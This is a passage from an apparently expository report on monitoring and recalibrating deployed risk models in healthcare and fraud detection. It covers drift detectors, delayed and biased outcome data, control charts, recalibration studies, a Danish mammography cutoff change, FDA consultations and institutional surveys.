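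Monitoring inputs means comparing this month's ages, laboratory results or image features with those from a reference period. In Aberdeen, a check of the software version stored with each mammogram would have revealed the equipment upgrade immediately. But inputs also change for harmless reasons, and sometimes only by chance. A hospital that tests 200 inputs a month at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten alarms each month even if nothing has changed.

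Scores are more selective, because an input that the model ignores can't affect them. But a real rise in cases and a scanner that reads high can both raise scores. And when thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers, the overall distribution of scores may barely move. If 500 fraudulent payments out of 100,000 payments fall below the cutoff after previously scoring above it, only 0.5% of all scores have crossed it, but at the running example's base rate of 2%, sensitivity would drop from 80% to 55%.

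### Input alarms and steady performance

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) shows how differently these monitors can behave. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A model checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The study tracked the model's average AUC and also ran a monitor that needed no diagnoses, which compared features of recent images and the model's outputs with those from an earlier period.

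The model's AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the monitor that tracked images and model outputs detected the change in the data, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data, and recommend monitoring both performance and the data.

The AUC may have stayed steady because the model performed well on the new patients, in which case the input alarm was correct but nobody needed to retune anything. Alternatively, the errors at a given cutoff may have changed without affecting AUC, which measures only ranking. Averaging over 14 findings could also have hidden a problem with one of them. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospitals in their data, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

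The image-and-output monitor also needed many images. When the researchers added extra male patients to samples of 4,000 images, it detected the change once the added men made up 40% of the sample, but it never detected the change in samples of 500. Its sensitivity also varied by age. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18–35 but needed a 30% addition of patients over 65. A small clinic might wait months for 4,000 X-rays and might still miss a change among its older patients.

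*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* found closer agreement. The study took a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays and switched it to images from a different equipment manufacturer, age group or hospital department. AUC fell in every case, and the drift monitor reacted. The changes were sudden and complete, so this was an easier test than a real hospital would usually provide.

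An input alarm is therefore a good reason to check outcomes, but not to move the cutoff. A monitor may detect a shift that is irrelevant to the model's task, or one that is relevant but harmless. The title of a study by Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, reflects this distinction.

### How confirmed outcomes mislead

Outcomes measure errors directly, but they often arrive late. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and the dispute can last months. A cancer that screening misses may go undetected until the woman develops symptoms, perhaps years later.

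Delay also biases the most recent figures. Suppose a bank's true PPV is 25%, but it confirms only 72% of the fraud among its flags within a month. If it counts the unconfirmed flags as false alarms, last month's PPV appears to be 18%. The bank can allow for this by comparing last month's figure with the figures for earlier months as they stood after one month.

Many institutions also learn the truth only about the cases they flag. A positive medical test leads to a biopsy but a negative one usually doesn't, so nobody finds the cancers that the test missed. Medical statisticians, who call this verification bias, can still measure PPV but not sensitivity. Payment fraud can have the opposite problem. Customers eventually report many of the fraudulent payments that a bank lets through, but a blocked payment never produces a dispute, so the bank has to ask the customer whether it was genuine.

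Even a complete and careful sample can become unrepresentative. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its tool on 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its patient mix. If the tool is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, the monthly check shows 89% accuracy. If the patient mix then reverses, accuracy across the hospital's actual patients drops to 81%, but the check will still show 89% until the hospital changes the sample.

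A change in errors is hardest to see when a flag leads to treatment that works. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Clinicians can offer a follow-up appointment after five days. Suppose that 25 of every 100 flagged patients would return without an appointment, and that the appointments prevent seven of those returns. The hospital then records a PPV of 18%, although the model was right about the risk in all 25 cases. A manager who mistook this for a rise in false alarms might raise the cutoff, and some of the patients helped by the appointments would then lose them.

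The bias can also go the other way, when acting on a prediction makes it look correct. A hospital may be quicker to readmit a patient the model has labelled high-risk, and a bank that charges risky borrowers more may push some of them into default. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalibrating a model in repeated rounds to allow for such reactions, with a mathematical guarantee on the risk throughout. The method was tested in numerical experiments on credit default.

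Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, compare ways to monitor a model when treatment changes the outcomes it predicts. The most direct is to randomise who gets treated. If each flagged patient has an 80% chance of getting a follow-up appointment, the patients who don't get one show what happens without intervention. Each of them counts five times in the calculation, because they also represent four patients who got the appointment.

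A hospital that won't randomise can instead estimate how likely clinicians were to offer each patient an appointment. This works only if clinicians sometimes depart from the model's advice, and if they have no unrecorded reasons for doing so that also affect the outcome. The hospital can't fully verify that there are no such reasons. Departures also become rarer as the model improves, because clinicians who trust it will offer appointments to nearly everyone it flags.

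Another option is to have the model predict each patient's risk with and without the appointment, then check whether its predictions for the care each patient received are too extreme. This needs no weighting, but the result is harder to interpret than PPV.

In simulations with a sudden rise in patients' risk, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allowed for treatment. Randomising sped up detection only in some settings. A naive monitor, which ignored treatment, was the fastest when the rise affected all patients but among the slowest in some other settings. It was the fastest partly because the appointments had already lowered the recorded PPV before the rise. The simulations covered one kind of model, and Feng and colleagues recommend that each institution simulate its own case before choosing a method.

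### How a control chart works

A control chart separates a real change from ordinary monthly variation. Suppose a bank has long had a PPV of 25%, and every month it establishes the truth about 100 flags chosen at random. Even if nothing changes, the monthly figure will vary with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{100}} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The usual chart has a centre line at 25% and control limits three standard errors away, at 12% and 38%. The bank plots each month's PPV and investigates if a point falls outside the limits.

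Suppose PPV drops to 18%. In any month, the chance of finding 12 or fewer true cases among the 100 flags is 7%, so the bank would wait 14 months on average for an alarm. Setting the limits two standard errors from the centre would shorten the average wait to under three months. But the lower limit on each chart would then cause a false alarm about once every four years, so a bank with 20 such charts would have about five false alarms a year.

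To work out how many flags the bank must check, let $v_0$ be the old PPV and $v_1$ the new one. The standard formula for a single test is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{v_0(1-v_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{v_1(1-v_1)}}{v_0 - v_1}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is set by the risk of a false alarm and $z_\beta$ by the chance of detecting a real fall. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, so detecting a fall from 25% to 18% takes about 220 checked flags. With the stricter limit of three standard errors, it takes about 540. At 100 flags a month, collecting even 220 takes more than two months, plus the time it takes for outcomes to arrive.

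Plotting each month separately can miss a gradual fall, because a run of slightly low months can be as strong evidence of a fall as one very low month. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines the evidence across months in a running total. In this example, the total would rise by 0.21 for every false alarm and drop by 0.79 for every true case, but never go below zero. At a PPV of 25% the total tends to fall back towards zero, while at 18% its rise averages about 0.03 per flag until it crosses a limit. If the bank set that limit so that the CUSUM chart wrongly signalled a fall as rarely as the three-standard-error chart, it would detect the real fall after roughly 450 flags on average, compared with 1,400 for the three-standard-error chart.

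In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) used monthly control charts to monitor a model at a hospital in Amsterdam through a year of the pandemic and found no drift. The model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. The study covered 3,035 emergency department visits between October 2021 and September 2022. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell far enough to cross a control limit. Monthly AUC and two other measures of performance still stayed within their limits.

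The study avoided most of the usual problems with outcome data. Every patient had a blood culture, so the researchers knew the result whatever the model predicted. Because the model ran silently, its predictions couldn't change anyone's treatment. Few institutions could monitor a working alert under such good conditions.

Even so, the charts could have missed a moderate decline. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so chance alone could move the monthly AUC by about 0.1 in either direction. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 and averaged 0.78. That is about as much variation as one would expect from an unchanged model, but a month with a true AUC of 0.70 would not have stood out. The charts also began 18 months into the pandemic, and their limits were calculated from the same months being tested. Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a year is short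 and that the model might not stay stable if the share of positive cultures changed quickly.

None of the three measures describes the errors at a particular cutoff. The study is good evidence that the model's performance didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that a cutoff chosen in 2021 would have produced the same errors a year later.

### What an audit of unflagged cases would settle

A reliable alarm on a PPV chart shows that PPV has shifted, but not why. In the running example of 100,000 cases a month, at least three changes could lower PPV from 25% to 18%.

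| What changes | True cases flagged | False alarms | All flags | PPV | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 | 25% | 400 |
| Base rate falls from 2% to 1.35% | 1,080 | about 4,930 | about 6,010 | 18% | 270 |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 54% | 1,080 | 4,900 | 5,980 | 18% | 920 |
| False positive rate rises from 5% to 7.4% | 1,600 | about 7,250 | about 8,850 | 18% | 400 |

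The rise in the false positive rate shows up in the number of flags. But a lower base rate and a loss of sensitivity produce almost the same number of flags and the same number of true cases among them, so even someone who examined every flagged case without error couldn't tell the two apart. If fraud has become rarer, the cost argument favours a higher cutoff, but if thieves have learned to avoid detection, a higher cutoff would let even more of them through.

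An audit of unflagged cases can distinguish a fall in the base rate from a fall in sensitivity. Among 1,000 unflagged cases chosen at random, reviewers would find about three true cases if the base rate had fallen and about ten if sensitivity had. Treating six or more as a sign of lost sensitivity would give the right answer more than nine times in ten in either situation. The audit wouldn't detect small changes, because reviewers would normally find about four true cases.

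The bank could find more missed cases for the same effort by sampling mostly from scores just below the cutoff. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, about half of the 400 cases missed in a normal month are among the 7% of unflagged cases nearest the cutoff. U.S. Bank's tests covered this range before the bank stopped them. Some of the sample should still come from much lower scores, because a thief who has learned to look like an ordinary customer may score far below the cutoff.

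Reviewers should not know which cases the system flagged, because the flag may influence their verdict. When a flag blocks the event itself, an audit also needs some flagged cases that nobody acts on. A bank could let through 100 randomly chosen flagged payments of $50 each. At a PPV of 25%, about 25 would be fraudulent, and the bank would lose about $1,250. A hospital can't ignore 100 sepsis alerts, but it could run a new version silently before switching it on, as in Amsterdam, or randomise a milder response such as a follow-up appointment.

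### What the FDA has asked

US regulators have not settled on a method. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, observes that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how they will behave in a changing hospital. It put six groups of questions to the public:

- which measures of performance people use, and over what period
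- how they monitor devices, and how they divide the work between software and human experts
- where their data come from, and how they deal with gaps
- what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline
- how the behaviour of users affects performance over time
- what barriers, incentives and privacy concerns they have met

The FDA was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical care. It stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

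More than 100 comments arrived, and according to MedTech Dive the commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Hospital and surgeons' groups wanted manufacturers to do it. Manufacturers' groups opposed new universal requirements and asked the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. Patients wanted more openness, including notice when a model changes.

Callbacks from the Aberdeen mammography tool jumped after an upgrade to other equipment, although the tool itself had not changed. This is a clear counterexample to one manufacturers' group's argument that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale.

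The FDA has since asked more questions, but no binding monitoring rule has followed. Its January 2025 draft guidance had already recommended that developers plan to monitor their devices after sale (Healthcare Dive). That guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An international draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), also has sections on monitoring and real-world performance.

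In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring methods it raises, which include repeating benchmark tests, watching for drift and having clinicians review samples of cases. Clinician review comes closest to an audit, provided the samples include cases in which the device raised no concern. The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade makes sense only if the monitoring can detect harm soon enough to limit it.

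The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, which announced the award on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI will help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them, and is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive gave no timetable.

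## Whether retuning improves decisions

A hospital that notices a change in its errors can correct its scores or move its cutoff. There is good evidence that recalibration makes predicted risks more accurate, often by a lot. It is much less certain that it also leads to better decisions, because most studies test it on old records. One of the few examples from live use, a breast-screening programme in Denmark, is hard to interpret.

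### Replaying old records

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects roughly 10–20% of adults in hospital. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built models to predict it at one Korean hospital, then tested them there, at a second Korean hospital and on intensive-care records from Boston. They recalibrated each model at each site with isotonic regression. This method replaces a score with the observed frequency of kidney injury among patients with similar scores, and it never reverses the order of two patients. Recalibration reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by 76–94% for the three deep learning models.

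The reduction is so large partly because the original scores were poor probabilities, even at the hospital where the researchers built the models. Among patients there whom one model scored above 0.789, only 40% had kidney injury, when accurate scores would have meant at least 79%. Recalibration was therefore correcting an error present since training, so the reduction is little evidence of how much recalibration helps when a well-calibrated model drifts.

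The correction also needed outcomes from each site, so a hospital installing the model would have to collect some first. A hospital could also flag exactly the same people using a cutoff on the raw score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their retrospective data can't show whether alerts would change clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing retuning over time. It used records of COVID-19 patients from 12 Northwell Health hospitals in the New York area. The researchers developed a calculator to predict 28-day survival, using patients admitted before 23 April 2020. About 23% of these patients died within 28 days, compared with 11% of the 25,677 admitted over the next two years. The unchanged calculator therefore greatly overestimated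 later patients' risk of death. Its average calibration error was 11.9 percentage points, almost exactly the fall in mortality, but its AUC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

After every 500 new patients, the updating program checked calibration on the most recent 2,000. If the error exceeded three points, the program recalibrated the intercept and slope. This reduced the error over the two years to 1.6 points. Changing only the intercept reduced it to 2.1, as one would expect when most of the error came from a lower death rate.

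Levy and colleagues also used decision curve analysis to estimate what better calibration would do for decisions. This method calculates a model's net benefit at a chosen risk cutoff $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives among $N$ patients. The last factor is the weight on a false alarm and follows from the cost formula for the cutoff. At a 20% cutoff, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a missed case. If a model flags 100 patients at that cutoff and 10 of them die, the total before dividing by $N$ is $10 - 90/4 = -12.5$, so flagging nobody would have been better. Net benefit is negative whenever PPV is lower than the risk cutoff, which can easily happen if a model overestimates risk.

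Without updates, all the models that Levy and colleagues tested had a negative net benefit across a wide range of cutoffs, and updating them made it mostly positive. So a clinician who had relied on the old calculator's risks would often have done better to ignore it. But the net benefit calculation assumes that clinicians follow the cutoff and that every correct flag is equally useful, and no clinician in the study acted on the updated scores.

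The replay's timing was at least realistic, since each update was made only after a 28-day wait for outcomes, as a working system would require. Levy and colleagues found that an earlier approach without this delay gave overly optimistic results.

### How much to change

Slower drift also worsens calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who built several kidney injury models from 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk, although how well the models ranked patients by risk stayed fairly stable.

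Davis and colleagues later used a testing procedure to decide when to update a kidney injury model and how extensively. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, this led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice in six years. The updated model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year.

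Frequent retraining can do worse than simpler updates because each new fit also picks up chance patterns in the latest data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, but that refitting never performed better than simple recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* recommends setting aside a current sample before any update. A hospital could try an intercept change first, then use the patients it had set aside to test whether a slope change or a refit does any better.

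Even an intercept change should use recent outcomes for individual patients where possible, not just the new base rate. Across 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, for example, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk of death predicted by EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were probably operating on patients with more risk factors but getting better results. Multiplying the odds to reflect the lower death rate would reduce a 7.6% risk only to about 5.3%, still nearly twice the actual average. An intercept fitted to recent predictions and outcomes would make the average predicted risk match actual mortality.

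### A cutoff raised during a screening programme

Until November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region. The programme then introduced Transpara, a commercial AI tool that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 5 or less, and two read the rest with the tool's help. On 3 May 2022 the programme raised the cutoff to 7, so fewer women had a second reader. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

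*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compares 60,751 women screened before the AI tool was introduced with 58,246 screened afterwards. The number of readings fell by about a third. *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase* (Hall, 2024) also reports results before and after the cutoff change. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the callback rate gives the share of women with a detected cancer.

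| Measure | Two readers for everyone | AI, cutoff of 5 | AI, cutoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 3.09% | 2.69% | 2.26% |
| Called back without cancer | 2.39% | 1.82% | 1.47% |
| Cancer detected | 0.70% | about 0.87% | about 0.79% |
| Invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes | 76.7% | 85.5% | 70.2% |

After the programme raised the cutoff, fewer women had unnecessary callbacks and positive predictive value rose from about 32% to 35%. But radiologists found fewer cancers per woman screened, and more of the invasive ones had spread.

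Chance could easily explain the drop in detection. The difference was 0.08 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.15, based on the roughly 26,000 women who attended before the change and 32,000 after it, as estimated from the overall averages. The new cutoff also affected only women who scored 6 or 7, and few cancers score that low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined 737 screen-detected cancers, of which at most 53 (7%) scored 7 or less on Transpara 1.7, the version the Danish programme then used. If that share was similar in Denmark, detection would have fallen by less than the observed 9% even if the single readers had missed all of those cancers. Lauritzen and colleagues suggest that the lymph-node result may also reflect small numbers and large monthly variation.

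The drop in callbacks is harder to attribute to the tool or the cutoff. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, reports a callback rate of 2.5% for the screening round that ended in September 2020. The 3.09% just before the tool was introduced was therefore unusually high, and part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Radiologists may also have become more comfortable with the tool. Knowing which examinations it had marked as probably normal could also have made them less willing to call those women back.

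The women also differed in how long they had gone between screenings. The pandemic and a shortage of radiologists had lengthened the typical gap from 845 days to 993, which gives cancers more time to grow and become visible. The tool also marked suspicious areas on some of the images, in addition to choosing the number of readers. Lauritzen and colleagues planned to measure those effects separately in later work, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

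The most important missing figure is the number of cancers the radiologists overlooked. The study followed women for at least 180 days, which two radiologists, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, considered too short to assess missed cancers. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* also reports that they warned that finding more cancers at screening may not reduce interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The researchers expected to have two years of follow-up by November 2024. In February 2026, Vejborg, who heads the programme, still listed interval cancers as the next thing to examine.

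By then the programme had moved to Transpara 2.1. In the study of 737 cancers, 58 received the top score on the newer version but had scored 9 or lower on the older one. Reassuring results for a cutoff of 7 on the old version wouldn't show that 7 is right for the new one.

Vejborg says the main goal of introducing AI was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Raising the cutoff must have saved some second readings. The fall in callbacks could matter just as much, since Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination takes as much work as 30–50 readings. Four fewer callbacks per 1,000 women would then save as much work as 120–200 readings. The workload goal was probably met, but whether quality stayed stable depends on the missing data on interval cancers.

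### How retuning can do harm

An institution that recalibrates on a small sample may change a cutoff that was already right. Suppose a ward confirms 20 cases of sepsis in a typical month. Chance makes that number vary by about four or five, so if the ward recalibrates its model every month to match the latest count, the model will often display a risk of 8% or 12% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found in simulations that when the event rate was constant, updated models were worse calibrated than models left alone, although updating helped when the rate changed.

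This was less of a danger for Levy and colleagues because Northwell had many patients. With 2,000 patients and a death rate of 11%, chance moves the observed rate by about 0.7 percentage points, well below the three-point trigger for an update. At a small hospital using the same rule on 100 patients, chance would move the rate by about three points and would often trigger a needless recalibration.

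Recalibration can also undo a model's benefits. In the earlier hospital-return example, flagged patients had a 25% risk of returning if they had no follow-up appointment and an 18% risk if they had one. Suppose the hospital offers appointments to everyone whose displayed risk is above 20% and recalibrates on recorded outcomes. The displayed risk falls to 18%, so these patients stop getting appointments and their recorded return rate rises to 25% again. The next recalibration brings the appointments back, and the cycle repeats.

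A prediction of death may help cause the death. Northwell's staff used their survival calculator extensively, including in triage and palliative care discussions. If a forecast of likely death led a patient's family to choose comfort care over intensive treatment, the patient's death would make the forecast look accurate. Levy and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened, and it could have affected the outcomes used for recalibration.

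A new scanner is not the only change that can make a base-rate correction move the cutoff the wrong way. Take the earlier case in which thieves learn to avoid detection, so that sensitivity drops from 80% to 54% and flags from 6,500 to 5,980 while the base rate stays at 2%. Assume that every fraudulent payment's score falls by the same amount. The bank doesn't know about the thieves' new methods, so it puts the old sensitivity and false positive rate into the confusion-matrix formula:

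$$p = \frac{0.0598 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} \approx 1.3\%$$

The bank concludes that fraud has fallen by a third and raises its cutoff. In the table, one missed fraud still counts as 18 false alarms.

| Response | Raw cutoff | False alarms | Missed frauds | PPV | Total, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.645 | 4,900 | 920 | 18% | about 21,500 |
| Correct for a lower base rate | 1.82 | about 3,380 | about 1,060 | 22% | about 22,400 |
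| Best cutoff for the new scores | 1.45 | about 7,220 | about 770 | 15% | about 21,000 |

The correction lets through about 140 more frauds a month and makes the total about 5% worse than if the bank had done nothing. The bank should have lowered its cutoff. It would probably not realise this for a while, because PPV has improved and next month's estimate of the base rate, 1.2%, will seem to confirm that fraud is down. An audit of unflagged payments would expose the error.

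A correction that was right during a surge can stay in place too long. Northwell's hospitals admitted an average of about 36 of the study's patients a day, so replacing a window of 2,000 patients took eight weeks. With another four weeks' wait for outcomes, patients from a surge could influence the scores for about 12 weeks after it ended, or longer if admissions then dropped.

In the running example, when the base rate rises to 6%, correcting the scores avoids the equivalent of about 4,800 false alarms a month. If the base rate returns to 2% and the surge cutoff stays in place, it adds the equivalent of about 2,900 false alarms a month compared with the original cutoff. Suppose a surge lasts two months, and the correction arrives after the first month and stays for two months after the surge ends. The correction avoids about 4,800 during the surge and adds about 5,800 afterward, so the bank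 or hospital would have done better to leave the cutoff alone.

### Which trial would settle the question

The evidence justifies recalibrating displayed risks when they are clearly wrong and the institution has plenty of recent, reliable outcome data. It doesn't yet show that repeatedly retuning cutoffs helps patients live longer or reduces banks' losses.

A trial of two cutoffs needs to randomise only the cases that fall between them, because everyone else gets the same treatment under either. The Danish programme could have randomly assigned half the women who scored 6 or 7 to one reader and half to two, then counted interval cancers in both groups over the next two years. Both groups would have been screened in the same months and had their images read by the same radiologists, which would have avoided most of the problems with the before-and-after comparison.

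A Swedish trial has already measured this outcome. According to The ASCO Post, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion, an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with double reading. Because the trial compared whole screening methods, it can't show whether 5 or 7 is the better cutoff, but it shows that screening programmes can randomise women and follow them for long enough to measure interval cancers.

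A cutoff trial would have to be large too. Suppose one in 1,000 women who score 6 or 7 develops an interval cancer after two radiologists read her mammogram. The trial would then need about 50,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an extra 0.5 interval cancers per 1,000 with a single reader, at the usual one-sided 5% level. The Capital Region's whole target population is about 220,000 women, only some of whom score 6 or 7, so several regions would probably have to take part.

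Testing repeated retuning requires a different design, since the right cutoff in January may be wrong by June. A group of hospitals could start with a fixed cutoff and switch, in random order over a year or two, to correcting their scores by a rule written in advance. At any date, researchers would compare deaths and staff hours spent on false alarms between the hospitals that had switched and those still waiting, under the same influenza season. They would look for sepsis in the same way whether or not the system had flagged the patient. Hospitals would need to agree on the design before the next epidemic, because in April 2020 it was already too late to start such a trial.

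## Whether institutions have the means to monitor

A hospital has to know its own error rates before it can retune a cutoff sensibly or join a trial of retuning. Local control requires that hospitals and banks can measure those rates, and vendor control requires that they can at least send the vendor their outcomes. Surveys in the US and the UK suggest that large institutions often can, while many small, independent ones don't check most of their models.

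### What US hospitals check

The American Hospital Association surveys every US hospital about its information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief, analyses the 2024 replies of 2,253 acute care hospitals, a response rate of 51%. About 71% used predictive models in their electronic records. The association asked these hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system" for accuracy, for bias, and after installation.

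Among hospitals, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had checked all or most for bias, such as a false positive rate that differs between racial groups. 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after installation. Including hospitals that did this for only some or a few models raises the figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring after installation. Hardly any of the rest seem to have answered "none". Most chose "don't know", although the chief information officer typically filled in the form. Someone else in those hospitals may be monitoring the models, but a nurse who gets too many false alarms might struggle to find out who.

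Using the 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes these as shares of 2,425 hospitals using predictive models, but that was the whole sample, and only about 65% of hospitals used such models. The 61% also appears to leave out hospitals that checked only some of their models. For the same year, Chang and colleagues report 63% for all or most models and 80% for any.

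Even the newer figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice a change in a model's errors. A hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model at a different hospital. A single check a month after installation would count as "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The survey didn't ask whether anyone measured errors at the cutoff in use or looked at unflagged cases.

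Hospitals also vary widely around these averages. The table shows what share of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had checked all or most of those models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
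| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system makes more difference than its size, and the gap between system and independent hospitals is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones.

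Patient numbers may explain part of this. A small hospital that admits 1,000 patients a year, 4% of them with sepsis, would need more than six years to collect the 250 or so confirmed cases needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity. Twenty such hospitals in one system could pool their records and have enough cases in under four months, though the pooled estimate could hide a problem at one of them.

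Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models, and less at rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Hospitals can still test models they buy, and customers of the leading records vendor check theirs more often than other vendors' customers do. That may be because the vendor makes testing easier or because its customers have more staff.

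These results support vendor control for small hospitals, which often don't monitor their models. But a hospital that can't spare staff to check charts for sepsis can't easily send the vendor reliable outcome data either. A vendor that learns mainly from large systems will therefore know least about small hospitals, even though they rely on it more than other sites do.

### UK financial firms and the models they buy

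The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

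UK financial firms report knowing much less about third-party AI systems than about their own. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24% claimed it of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024, though the regulators caution that the two surveys differed in respondents and scope.

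In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms described how well they understood the AI they used, without distinguishing models they had built from those they had bought. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they had only a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The Bank attributed this largely to third-party models, and the new survey, which covers those models separately, supports that explanation.

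Neither question measures whether a firm can monitor a model. A bank can count how many flagged payments were fraudulent without understanding how its fraud model works. It needs the scores and the outcomes, and it already has many of the outcomes. Understanding the model becomes more useful once the error rate has changed and the bank wants to know why. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI reported monitoring measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. A firm can calculate such a measure once before launch and never look at it again, so this figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the "around half" that reported ongoing monitoring in 2026.

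Vendors' assurances are a poor substitute for monitoring, because a vendor's tests can't cover a change in one bank's customers unless the bank supplies recent outcomes. If the bank relies on the vendor's assurance and the vendor hears only about complaints, neither will notice a gradual loss of sensitivity. Firms seem aware of the difficulty. When the 2026 survey asked about governance problems, 54% chose applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

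Larger institutions are probably better able to monitor their models in finance as well. In the 2024 survey, the median firm had nine uses of AI, while the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. A bank with many models can spread the cost of a monitoring team across them, but a lender with a single purchased fraud model would have to hire people with much the same skills for that model alone, or pay someone outside the firm.

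### What a user needs from the vendor

Even a well-staffed institution can't monitor properly unless the vendor provides the raw scores, notice of new versions, the base rate that the scores reflect, and a way to change the cutoff.

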